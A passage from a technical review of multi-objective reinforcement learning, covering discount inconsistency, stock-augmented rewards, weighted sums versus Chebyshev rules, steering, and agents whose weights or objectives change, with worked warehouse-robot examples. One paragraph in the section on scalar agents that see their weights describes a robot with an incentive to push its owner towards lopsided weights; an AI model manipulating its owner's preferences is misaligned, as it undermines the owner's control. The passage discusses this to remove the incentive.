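| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

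The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

The algebra shows why. Each objective's value is today's reward plus its own discount times tomorrow's value, Vᵢ = Rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ′. The weighted sum of two objectives is therefore

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′

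Today, the agent weights tomorrow's values by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂, but tomorrow it will weight them by w₁ and w₂. The ratio between the weights is the same on both days only if γ₁ = γ₂.

Pitis proves that no Markovian combination of objectives with different discounts can satisfy all three of the following assumptions. The first is that the objectives and their combination all obey the standard axioms of choice under risk. The second is that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The third is that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's preferences. When the discounts are equal, the same assumptions support an ordinary weighted sum. The theorem is therefore one of the better arguments for adding objectives up, and a reason for care when their discounts differ.

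The repair is for the agent to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount after every step, which requires storing only one extra number per objective. On the first day, playing gains 0.5 and loses 0.3 from missed work. By the second day, the weight on play has fallen to 5/9 of the weight on work. Playing now gains only about 0.28 and still loses 0.3, so the agent works, as planned.

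Over a long life, however, this repair can leave one objective with almost no weight. Suppose the warehouse robot discounts near misses by a factor of 0.90 a day and battery wear by 0.99. The weight on near misses relative to battery wear falls to about 6% of its original value after 30 days and to less than 0.01% after 100 days. The robot is still following the plan that looked best on its first day, and that plan gave almost no weight to near misses in the distant future. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and argues that it is a good reason not to insist on perfect consistency over a long horizon.

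Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which moves the weights part of the way back towards their current starting values at every step. In a variant of the example, the agent gradually comes to want one day of play in ten. With a strong memory of earlier preferences (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by its first-day preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, or 97% of the maximum. With no memory, it plays for the first five days and the value falls to 2.635. This is a single small example, but it suggests that an agent can keep most of the benefit of planning ahead without being bound entirely by its first-day preferences.

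A designer could also impose the same discount on every objective, though Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct one. For the robot, a discount suited to battery wear would also give weight to near misses far into the future, which seems an improvement. The same discount might suit other short-term objectives less well.

### Making one policy the best

Defenders of scalar reward can object that an owner needs only a good policy, not a complete ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate agree that the problem is much easier in that case. If a policy never randomises and depends only on the current state, the designer can make it optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the action it would take and −1 for any other. Such a reward can make the robot choose balanced mode, which no weighted sum of deliveries and safety can do.

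But the designer has to know the right policy before writing this reward, and finding that policy was supposed to be the agent's job. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals as behaviour, since it leaves the agent little to work out. The reward also contains no information about deliveries or safety. If a blocked aisle made balanced mode dangerous, the robot would still receive the most reward for using it. And if the robot couldn't manage balanced mode, it could not learn from the reward whether fast or careful mode was the better substitute.

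A single Markovian reward can't express every kind of behaviour. No such reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes always playing rock optimal. A Markovian reward also can't express "always go in the same direction" while leaving the direction open. If going left everywhere and going right everywhere are both optimal, so is every policy that goes left in some states and right in others.

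Skalse and Abate suggest that a Markovian reward cannot express some rules, such as the worst-off rule, because the best action depends on what the agent has already collected. But memory isn't necessary when only expected returns matter. Szepesvári gives the standard proof that a memoryless policy can reproduce the visit counts of any policy with memory. In each state, the memoryless policy picks actions at random, each with the same frequency as the original policy did. The obstacle is then the randomness, since an owner may not want a robot whose random decisions are hard to explain and account for. However, checking whether any memoryless policy that doesn't randomise meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

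### Putting the past into the state

The more powerful reply is to add a running tally to the state, so that a reward can depend on the past and still be Markovian. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) develops a general form of this idea, adding to the state a "stock" with one number for each objective. Without discounting, the stock is the total reward so far plus a starting amount that the designer chooses.

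Let f be the utility function that the owner applies to the final totals. The scalar reward for each step is then the change in utility:

reward = f(stock after the step) − f(stock before the step)

These rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. Suppose the owner judges each day by the lower of its two totals, so that f(x) = min(x₁, x₂). The robot starts the day at (0, 0). A delivery takes it to (1, 0) and gives a reward of 0, because the lower total is still 0. A unit of safety margin then takes it to (1, 1) and gives a reward of 1. The robot is always rewarded for improving whichever objective is behind, which no fixed weights could achieve. Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing hunger and thirst has the same form.

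Changing the starting amount also lets one agent pursue different targets. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses utility for any distance between its stock and zero. It collects three apples if it starts with −3 and two if it starts with −2. They also trained a single agent to reach a range of specific scores in the video game Pong. To aim for a minimum safety margin of 3 each day, the designer could start the robot every morning with a safety stock of −3 and penalise any shortfall left in the evening. If some policy always meets the minimum, minimising the average shortfall finds one that does. Once the designer adds deliveries to the utility function, that guarantee depends on the size of the penalty for a shortfall.

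Tracking the stock also lets a single reward express risk aversion. A risk-averse owner who values each extra delivery a little less than the last can satisfy the independence axiom, but the value of the next delivery depends on how many came before, so the reward needs a running total. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward on the original states can reproduce such a utility function over all possible histories.

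Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that adding the stock to the state lets a single reward express average utility but not, in general, the utility of the average. A single reward therefore still cannot express a limit on the average over possible runs, or a strict priority. Nor can it express the preference of an owner who finds any chance of a negative return, however small, unacceptable. The paper's planning method can handle this last preference in tasks with a fixed end, because it tracks the whole distribution of returns.

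### What the stock costs an agent that never stops

Adding the two daily totals to the state means the robot has more situations to learn about. If each total can take 11 values, the number of states grows by a factor of up to 121. A neural network can generalise between similar totals, but the robot still needs experience with a wide range of them.

A harder problem is that an endless run has no final total. Ávila Pires and colleagues handle this case with discounting, which changes the rule for the stock c:

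c after the step = (c before the step + reward) / γ

Dividing by γ at every step keeps the stock on the same scale as the discounted rewards still to come, but it also magnifies past rewards. With γ = 0.99, a starting stock of −3 becomes about −69,500 after 1,000 steps without any reward. A robot that runs for years would have to act on stock values far outside the range it had seen before.

The guarantees also cover fewer utility functions. For endless runs, the utility must not jump or become arbitrarily steep, and scaling all returns down by γ must not change the owner's preferences. The lower of two totals meets both conditions, as does a penalty proportional to a shortfall, but a hard threshold does not. Suppose the owner cares only whether the return is above zero, and the agent can either take a reward of 1 now or wait. A delayed reward is smaller but still above zero, so waiting one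 more step never reduces the utility. A planner that compares one step at a time can therefore wait at every step and never collect the reward.

The simplest solution is to reset the totals every day, which turns one endless task into a series of short ones. This suits an owner who judges the robot by the day. But it leaves out anything that builds up over longer periods, such as a worker's total exposure to near misses, unless the designer thought to add another total for it.

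Running totals don't help when the owner cares about what the robot could do. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting state. They prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. For a robot that nobody resets, a similar requirement might be that it can always reach its charger, whether or not it goes there. In a known building, the designer can list the places from which the robot can't reach the charger and penalise them, but the list is wrong if a shelf falls across an aisle.

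Splitting the reward into several objectives doesn't solve this problem either, since each objective still scores only what happens. One proposed agent would separately learn how well it could reach the charger from each state and use that estimate in its main reward, but its designers haven't tested it.

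## Whether a weighted sum can find every good compromise

An owner who needs only one good policy, not a full ranking, still has to find weights that lead to it, and sometimes no such weights exist. How much this matters depends on whether the agent may randomise or alternate between behaviours, and on the period over which the owner judges the results.

### A compromise that no weight selects

No weighted sum of deliveries and safety selects the warehouse robot's balanced mode, which scores 4 on both, even though neither fast mode (10, 0) nor careful mode (0, 10) dominates it. With weight w on deliveries and 1 − w on safety, balanced mode always scores 4, while the better of the other two modes scores at least 5.

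A graph shows why, with deliveries on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the weighted sum means moving that line outwards, without tilting it, and choosing the last mode it touches. Balanced mode lies below the line joining fast and careful modes, which passes through (5, 5), so the moving line always touches fast or careful mode last. If balanced mode scored 6 on both objectives, it would lie above the line joining the other two and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

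A weighted sum misses the compromises inside any inward dent in a Pareto front. Researchers call such a dent a concave or non-convex region. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite Das and Dennis (1997) for this general result. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues raised the problem for reinforcement learning in 2008.

### Deep Sea Treasure

The usual test for this weakness is Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures. Their values rise with distance, from 1 for a treasure one step away to 124 for one 19 steps away. The two objectives are the value of the treasure and the time taken, with a reward of −1 for each step. The quickest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal, but the outcomes for the eight treasures between the two extremes all lie in a concave part of the Pareto front.

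Van Moffaert and colleagues trained agents on a weighted sum, using eleven evenly spaced weights on treasure from 0 to 1. The agents found only the two extreme treasures: the most valuable one with seven of the weights and the nearest one with the other four. This split results from the discount of 0.9 per step. After discounting, the most valuable treasure is worth about 18.6 and the journey to it carries a penalty of about 8.6, while the nearest treasure is worth 1 and carries a penalty of 1. The most valuable treasure therefore has the higher weighted sum when the weight on treasure exceeds about 0.30, as it does for the seven weights from 0.4 to 1.

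Evenly spaced weights can produce bunched policies even when the front has no dent. Suppose the robot had a continuous range of modes, in which x deliveries leave a safety margin of 10 − x²/10, for any x from 0 to 10. The best number of deliveries for weight w is then 5w/(1 − w), up to the maximum of 10:

| Weight on deliveries | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
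| Deliveries | 0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Four of the eleven weights give the same policy, and none of the eleven gives a policy between 7.5 and 10 deliveries. The spacing depends on how sharply the front curves, which the designer doesn't know in advance. It also depends on the units. Li, Ju and Shroff (2025) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective with much larger numbers can dominate the sum even with a small weight. If the owner of the original three-mode robot recorded safety in units ten times smaller, ten of the eleven weights would select careful mode.

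### If the robot may randomise

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that balanced mode isn't worth finding. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between fast and careful modes, it averages 5 on both objectives, which beats balanced mode's 4 on both. In Deep Sea Treasure, a coin toss between the nearest and most valuable treasures averages 62.5 units of treasure in 10 steps. The other eight treasures fall below the straight line between these two, so for each of them, some mixture of the two does better on average.

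Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of achievable value vectors is convex in problems with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, and policies that may randomise at each step. This means that if a robot can achieve two value vectors, it can also achieve every point on the straight line between them. Every policy that is best for some strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weights, some of which may be zero.

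Lu and colleagues say that researchers have wrongly believed for more than a decade that these sets are irregular, and they cite the 2008 paper as one example. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that convexity also follows from older results about how often a policy takes each action in each state. The dent in Deep Sea Treasure is also real for an agent that never randomises, so the original objection still applies to such an agent.

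Even when policies can randomise, knowing the weights that make a policy optimal may not be enough to find it in practice. Most Pareto-optimal policies lie on flat stretches of the front, between policies that never randomise. Only one exact set of weights makes every policy on a given stretch optimal, and the slightest error in those weights leaves only a corner of the stretch optimal. With the exact weights, all the policies on the stretch have the same weighted sum, so the algorithm may return any of them. For the warehouse robot, w = 0.5 gives permanent fast mode the same score as the coin toss.

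One way round this is to use a weighted sum only to find a starting point. Li and colleagues prove that the front lies on the surface of a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never randomise. Neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action they take in just one state. Their algorithm solves a single weighted problem to reach one corner, then moves along the front from corner to corner by checking the policies that differ from the current one by one action. This recovers the exact front, including the randomised policies on its faces, but requires complete knowledge of the environment's rules, which a learning robot doesn't have.

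Lu and colleagues instead add a bonus for randomness to every objective, much as Park and colleagues do:

maximise the weighted return + α × entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is, and α sets the size of the bonus. If the robot chooses one mode per day, it now picks each mode with a probability proportional to exp(score/α), where the score is the mode's weighted sum. With α = 1, a weight of 0.5 gives average scores of about (4.8, 4.8), and a weight of 0.55 gives about (6.8, 2.9), so the change from careful to fast mode is now gradual rather than abrupt. However, at equal weights the robot uses balanced mode on about 16% of days, which lowers the averages slightly from (5, 5).

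They prove that, with the bonus, each set of positive weights leads to exactly one value vector, that this vector changes continuously with the weights, and that the weights together reach the whole modified front. In tests on four simulated robots, their algorithm earned more reward than earlier weighted-sum methods, including envelope Q-learning. The tests used only weights fairly close to equal, so they show little about extreme preferences. On one robot, the largest bonus they tried lowered final performance.

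### When every day counts

The coin toss fails an owner who needs a score of at least 3 on both objectives every day. It averages 5 on each, but each day scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so one objective is always below 3. If the robot has to stay in one mode all day, only balanced mode meets this requirement, and no choice of weights on deliveries and safety selects it.

An owner like this cares about the utility of each outcome, averaged over outcomes, rather than the utility of the average outcome. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues recommend the same measure in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* for a policy that runs only once, such as one controlling a rescue rover.

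A weighted sum can still select balanced mode if the designer adds a third objective that scores −1 on any day that misses a threshold. Fast and careful modes then score −1 on it every day, and balanced mode scores 0. With weights of 0.5 on deliveries and safety and v on the new objective, the first two modes can earn at most 5 − v and balanced mode earns 4, so balanced mode earns the most whenever v is greater than 1. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only rules that depend on average returns. So whether a weighted sum can reach a compromise depends on which quantities the designer measures. However, the designer has to know about the threshold beforehand, and an owner who later changes it from 3 to 4.5 needs a new objective, not just a new weight.

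Chouaki and colleagues' algorithm uses the owner's utility function directly. For each action, a neural network predicts the probability of every combination of future returns. The agent adds the rewards it has already collected, applies the utility function to each possible total, and averages the results. Suppose the robot may change mode at noon and its scores build up evenly through the day. After a fast morning it has (5, 0). A fast afternoon would bring it to (10, 0), which fails, while a careful one would bring it to (5, 5), which passes. The agent therefore learns to favour a careful afternoon after a fast morning and a fast afternoon after a careful morning. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain also make decisions depend on the time and the rewards so far, and prove that an algorithm can come close to the best average utility.

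Letting the robot switch modes at noon also restores the argument against balanced mode, because a day split between the two extremes scores (5, 5) and satisfies the owner every time. If the owner judges each hour separately, balanced mode is again the only acceptable choice. The argument therefore depends on whether the robot can alternate between the extremes within the period the owner cares about.

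### Steering a long-run average

In a task that never ends, an agent can reach the averages of a coin toss without any randomness, by taking turns between behaviours. Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general method. The owner specifies a target set, which is a region where the long-run average of each reward should end up. The agent also needs a reference state to which it keeps returning, such as the charging dock. It then repeats four steps:

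1. On reaching the reference state, it calculates x, the average of all its reward vectors so far.
2. If x is inside the target set, it may do anything until its next return.
3. Otherwise, it finds the nearest point C in the target set and the direction u from x to C.
4. Until its next return, it follows the policy that earns the most in direction u.

Suppose the target is an average of at least 4.5 on both objectives, and the robot returns to its dock every night. After a first day in fast mode, the average is (10, 0). The nearest point in the target set is (10, 4.5), which differs only in safety, so the robot spends the second day in careful mode and the average becomes (5, 5). A fast third day moves it to about (6.7, 3.3), and a careful fourth day brings it back to (5, 5). Each new day changes the average less than the one before, so the departures from the target shrink.

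At each stage, the agent maximises a weighted sum whose weights are given by u. These weights depend on the agent's record so far, much like the multipliers in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method. Steering is therefore a reason to let the weights change, but not to abandon weighted sums inside the algorithm.

Mannor and Shimkin prove that the agent can steer into the target set if, from every point x outside it, some policy guarantees

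(φ − C) · u ≥ 0

Here φ is the average reward vector that the policy earns between returns to the reference state. On a graph, φ must lie on the far side of the line that passes through C at right angles to u. No method can reach a convex target set unless this condition holds. For a target of at least c on both deliveries and safety, the condition is hardest to meet in the direction that weights the two equally. Each mode's two scores add up to at most 10, and the coordinates of the target set's corner add up to 2c, so the robot can reach any target up to c = 5 but no higher.

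The guarantee holds even if other agents or the weather behave unpredictably. Mannor and Shimkin simulated a greenhouse with a target range for temperature and humidity, and weather chosen to push the averages out of that range. No policy that ignored the past could guarantee the target. Their learning algorithm considered only nine directions, with a separate learner for each, and in three sample runs of 100,000 steps the average stayed mostly along the edge of the target range. The number of directions needed for fine coverage can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

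If nothing interferes with the environment, a fixed randomised policy can reach every average that steering can. Steering still has the advantages of not choosing actions at random and of correcting for what has happened so far. Mannor and Shimkin also show how to handle limits that apply at every moment, by adding a reward that records each violation and steering its average to zero. An average of zero still allows occasional violations, as long as they become rare enough.

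The method also requires the agent to return to the reference state often enough, no matter what it or anyone else does. A robot that can get permanently stuck behind a fallen shelf doesn't satisfy this condition. Two later algorithms, w-steering and Q-steering, extend steering to learning Pareto-optimal behaviour. W-steering still requires knowing which states are sure to recur. Q-steering doesn't, and it performs much better than w-steering when that information is missing. It also lets a person view a plot of the Pareto front and move the target during learning.

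A more worrying problem for a robot with a long life is that the average gives old rewards as much weight as new ones. After 1,000 days at (5, 5), the robot could work in fast mode for 111 days in a row before its average safety margin fell below 4.5. Mannor and Shimkin suggest that future work should use a moving window or give recent rewards more weight. This would limit how much earlier safety margins could offset later low ones, but the owner would have to choose the length of the window.

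### Measuring the shortfall from an ideal

Another way to reach a dent is to replace the weighted sum with a nonlinear rule. Kubo and colleagues' method is a smoothed version of one such rule, Chebyshev scalarization, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point z is smallest:

minimise maxₖ wₖ |zₖ − Vₖ|

Here Vₖ is the policy's return on objective k. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and weight w on deliveries, the largest weighted shortfall is 10(1 − w) for fast mode, 10w for careful mode, and the larger of 6w and 6(1 − w) for balanced mode. Balanced mode therefore has the smallest such shortfall for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

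The range depends on where the designer puts the ideal point. At (100, 100), balanced mode wins only between about 0.49 and 0.51. The result also depends on whether the rule applies to averages or to single days. At equal weights, the coin toss beats balanced mode on averages because it falls short by 5 on each objective, while balanced mode falls short by 6. But on any single day the coin toss falls short by 10 on one objective, so an owner who applies the rule daily prefers balanced mode.

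Van Moffaert and colleagues found eight of the ten Pareto-optimal policies on Deep Sea Treasure with Chebyshev scalarization and two with the weighted sum. In a harder task, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 64 settings of the weights produced 38 non-dominated policies with the Chebyshev rule and 25 with the weighted sum. They also report that a single setting on Deep Sea Treasure led the Chebyshev agent to six different treasures during learning, and they count this as an advantage because one training run offers a choice of policies. But someone who picks a setting presumably wants one particular compromise. The agent may not have settled on one policy, because the ideal point moved whenever the agent found a better return and step-by-step Q-learning doesn't fit nonlinear rules well.

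Later work provides firmer guarantees. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for a chosen set of weights, provided the agent may use mixtures of policies. Alongside the main policy, the algorithm trains one extra policy per objective to estimate how well the agent could do on that objective alone. The main policy is at least weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every objective.

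Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build on the known result that the Chebyshev rule can reach every weakly Pareto-optimal solution with some choice of weights, whatever the shape of the front. That result assumes the algorithm finds the true minimum for each choice of weights, and finding it is NP-hard with neural networks. They therefore guarantee only a Pareto-stationary policy, meaning one where no small change to its parameters improves every objective at once. The number of samples needed to get within ε of such a policy grows roughly as 1/ε². A Pareto-stationary policy can still be far worse than the best compromise.

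They tested the algorithm on recorded data from the video app Kuaishou, with clicks, likes, comments, dislikes and watch time as objectives. Of the five methods compared, it did best on clicks, likes and watch time, but came third on dislikes and fourth on comments. These results show that the method is competitive, but not whether it found compromises that a weighted sum would have missed.

Some researchers still get good results with weighted sums. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network that takes the weights as an input, and it covered the whole front of Deep Sea Treasure after about 100,000 steps. However, they used a version of the game whose front has no concave regions, which they state their method can't recover.

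They also tried a task in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and uses fuel. Their best network reached a hypervolume of 133, against 105 for envelope Q-learning, partly because it could randomise, which let it cover more of the front. But its average utility over random weights was lower, at 0.27 against 0.34.

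## What happens when priorities or objectives change

The weights on a robot's objectives can change, and so can the rule that combines them or the list of objectives. Suppose a warehouse robot starts with equal weights on deliveries and safety. The owner might later give safety four times the weight of deliveries, which changes only the weights in the sum. They might instead require a score of at least 3 on both objectives every day, which no weighted sum of the two can express. They might add an objective that nobody has measured before, such as keeping quiet at night. Or the sensor that measures the robot's distance from people might fail, and the robot would no longer get a score for keeping its distance, although it must still do so.

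If the robot records each objective separately, it can re-score its past routes under new weights, but it can't score them on a new objective, such as noise, that it never recorded.

### New weights

The weights on objectives can change because prices or circumstances change. *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon, 2025) describes a network of small connected devices that needs high reliability during an emergency but should save battery power during routine monitoring.

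*Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) proposed storing a finite number of policies for reuse. When the weights change, the agent saves its current policy and that policy's value vector. It then computes each stored policy's value under the new weights, picks the best policy and improves it by further learning. Suppose the warehouse robot has stored fast mode (10, 0) and careful mode (0, 10). If the new weights are 0.3 on deliveries and 0.7 on safety, the two modes have values of 3 and 7, so the robot starts from careful mode. A few policies may cover the infinitely many possible weights well, as Natarajan and Tadepalli found in network routing and in a version of Buridan's ass, the puzzle of a donkey that can't choose between two equally good piles of hay.

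Their agent kept its estimates in tables, which is impractical for camera images. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Abels, Roijers and colleagues switched to neural networks and built a harder test called Minecart. The agent sees an image of a cart, a base and five mines containing two kinds of ore. It drives the cart to a mine, digs up ore and returns to the base to sell it. The objectives are the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used, and the weights represent prices. The possible prices fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy. In one region, fuel costs so much that it is best to collect nothing.

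The network takes the current weights as an input and predicts a separate return for each objective. It trains on every sampled step twice, once for the current weights and once for weights picked at random from those the agent has met before. After a long spell of mining one ore, the agent's memory contains little about the other, which is a problem if the other suddenly becomes valuable. Abels and colleagues therefore added a second memory that keeps whole episodes, chosen so that their returns are spread widely.

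They measured regret, the gap between the best achievable weighted return and the return the agent earned, so lower is better. The table gives average regret over ten runs for three of the agents, all using the second memory.

| Agent | Weights jump every 50,000 steps | Weights drift continuously |
|---|---|---|
| One network with the weights as an input | 0.180 | 0.219 |
| A stored network for each useful policy | 0.191 | 0.746 |
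| One network without the weights as an input | 0.285 | 0.430 |

Storing separate policies, as Natarajan and Tadepalli proposed, works well when changes are rare. In the last 250,000 steps of the first test, an agent that did this performed as well as the network that takes the weights as an input. When the weights drifted, the agent never had time to train a network properly for any of them. Its inaccurate estimates led it to keep old policies whose value it had overestimated and discard better new ones.

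The second memory also helped mainly when changes were rare. With jumps, it cut late regret from 0.184 to 0.068 for the network that takes the weights as an input. With drift, it made almost no difference, presumably because recent experience was already varied enough. Heo (2025), in *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management*, likewise found that agents trained on varying preferences handled a range of preferences significantly better than agents trained on a fixed one.

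### A scalar agent that can see its weights

Changing weights do not refute the view that one scalar reward is enough, because the current weights can be included in the state. The weighted sum is then an ordinary reward that depends on the state and the action, and the agent can learn to behave differently under different weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* uses an enlarged state of this kind.

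The remaining difference is mostly in how fast the agent learns. Abels and colleagues tested a network that sees the weights but predicts only the weighted total. Its closest counterpart has the same overall design and trains on weights chosen in the same way, but predicts each objective separately. With the second memory, the scalar version had a regret of 0.308 when the weights jumped and 0.430 when they drifted, compared with 0.220 and 0.287 for the version with separate predictions. A likely reason is that the version with separate predictions already has the formula for combining the objectives, while the scalar version has to learn from examples how the total depends on the weights.

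This evidence comes from one simulated task, but the comparison may overstate how well the scalar agent performs, because its memory held the separate rewards and it recalculated their total for each set of weights it trained on. An engineer who uses a scalar agent and wants it to reuse its experience in this way still has to record the reward for each objective separately.

Putting the weights into the state can also give the warehouse robot an incentive to push its owner towards lopsided weights. This happens if the robot maximises its total over many years and its behaviour affects which weights the owner chooses, because its best mode is worth 5 a day with equal weights, but fast mode is worth 9 with 0.9 on deliveries. The designer can remove the incentive by training the robot to act as if the current weights will last forever, which is how the networks in Minecart learn.

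### Objectives that come and go

In *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal*, Li, Chen and colleagues study agents whose set of objectives changes. The agent works through a sequence of tasks and receives rewards only for the current task's objectives, but it must remain able to pursue those of all earlier tasks. For example, the sensors used to reward a self-driving car for staying in the middle lane might break, while some passengers still want it to stay there.

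The CORe3 method uses a network with a shared part and a separate output, or head, for each objective. When a new objective arrives, the agent adds a head and keeps everything else, so it doesn't have to relearn how to move. The list of objective weights also grows, and another small network condenses it into a fixed-length code.

A second network, the reward model, learns to predict each objective's reward from the state and the action. While the real signal is available, the agent uses it to train that objective's part of the model. Once the signal disappears, the predictions replace it, and the agent keeps practising the old objective with new experience. A warehouse robot with a broken distance sensor could estimate its safety score from whatever else it observes. CORe3 doesn't need to store old experience, and it empties its memory at the start of every task.

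The cost of relying on predictions has a limit. Let δ be the largest error in any predicted reward, across all objectives, states and actions. With a discount of γ, the errors over a whole run add up to at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). The agent might overrate the policy it picks by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount. So the policy it picks is worse than the best one by at most

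2δ/(1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.05, the loss is at most 10 out of a maximum return of 100. But δ is the largest error in any situation, including situations that arose only after the signal was lost. If the owner rearranges the shelves after the sensor breaks, the model's distance estimates may be wrong, and there will be no new measurements to correct them. The bound also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the predicted rewards.

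### Measuring a whole set of policies

Li and colleagues mainly report hypervolume, the usual measure of how good a set of compromise policies is. To calculate it, one picks a reference point that is worse than every policy's value vector and draws a box from that point to each vector. The hypervolume is the total volume the boxes cover, counting overlaps once.

With a reference point of (−1, −1), the warehouse robot's boxes are 11 by 1 for fast mode, 1 by 11 for careful mode, and 5 by 5 for balanced mode, which scores 4 on both objectives. Together the boxes cover an area of 37, which is the hypervolume. Removing balanced mode lowers it to 21, but an owner who uses a weighted sum loses nothing, because they would never choose that mode. The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. From (0, 0), the boxes for fast and careful modes have no area, and balanced mode accounts for the entire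 hypervolume of 16.

Hypervolume can also make modest improvements look large when there are many objectives. If every policy moves 10% further from the reference point on each of five objectives, the hypervolume grows by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

Li and colleagues built four tests, each a sequence of five tasks with two objectives per task. In Fruit Tree Navigation, the agent chooses a path through a tree to a fruit with six nutrients. Another test uses a grid with five destinations. The other two use simulated robots, Ant and Hopper, with objectives such as saving energy and moving in particular directions. They compared CORe3 with fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of expandable network but ignores objectives without a reward signal. They also tested two standard methods for preventing forgetting, CLEAR, which replays stored experience from earlier tasks, and elastic weight consolidation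 (EWC), which discourages changes to connections that earlier tasks relied on. An "oracle" version of CORe3 received the true rewards for the old objectives. The table gives hypervolume over all objectives met so far, with fine-tuning set to 1.

| Test | EWC | CLEAR | CORe3 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 1.04 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 2.26 | 4.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Ant | 1.03 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
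| Hopper | 1.01 | 2.03 | 8.23 | 7.84 |

On average, CORe3 improved on fine-tuning by 293%, while CLEAR improved on it by 122%. The reported 171% lead over CLEAR, the best rival, is the difference between these figures in percentage points. CORe3's average hypervolume was 77% higher than CLEAR's. Most of the lead comes from Hopper, since the average improvements without that test are 150% and 128%. The standard deviation of CLEAR's results on Hopper, 3.49, exceeded their mean. Because Hopper has five objectives, a fourfold lead in hypervolume could come from policies that reach only about a third further on each objective.

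The comparison with the oracle is more impressive, because CORe3 fell short by only 3 percentage points on average. The gap was clear on Ant, though, and CORe3's lead on Hopper is presumably chance. On Ant, the fine-tuned agent lost about half its performance at moving in one direction after the reward for it disappeared, whereas CORe3 continued to improve. Predicted rewards seem to be a good substitute for real ones, at least while the environment works the same way as before.

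### A new rule for combining objectives

CORe3 assumes a weighted sum. A nonlinear rule is harder to give to a network, because there may be no short list of numbers that describes it. Deschamps and colleagues use the rule to switch parts of the network on and off, a method they call utility-based soft masking. It works as follows:

1. Rescale the returns on each objective to run from 0 to 1.
2. Divide each scale into r equal intervals, which makes a grid of rᵈ cells for d objectives.
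3. Average the owner's utility over each cell, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
4. Write these numbers in a list, add ones until the list is as long as the number of connections in a layer of the network, and multiply each connection by its number.

Suppose there are two objectives, each divided into three intervals, and the owner is satisfied only if both scores reach a third of their maximum. Four of the nine cells then contain 1 and five contain 0, so the mask turns off five connections per layer. If the owner raises both thresholds to two thirds, the mask turns off three more. Connections are assigned to cells arbitrarily, but similar rules produce similar masks and so share most of their connections. What the agent learns under one rule can therefore help with the next.

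The description gets coarser as objectives are added. A layer with 16,384 connections has room for 128 intervals per objective when there are two objectives, but only five when there are six.

In the experiments, the agent always has access to the current rule, but it can't keep a separate policy for each rule and its network can't grow. Deschamps and colleagues generated random rules under which more of an objective never lowers the utility. They trained each agent on a sequence of these rules, three in Deep Sea Treasure and 20 each in Four Room and Fruit Tree Navigation. They then measured average utility over a large set of rules generated the same way, with 100 rules in every test except Deep Sea Treasure.

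The mask helped most in Four Room, a grid world where the agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal. Final average utility was 0.768 with the mask, compared with 0.638 for the next-best method, 0.584 for EWC and 0.514 for the unmodified algorithm. The next-best method turns off a different fixed set of units for each rule, regardless of the rule's content. In Minecart, the mask's lead over the next-best method was much smaller, at 0.871 against 0.839.

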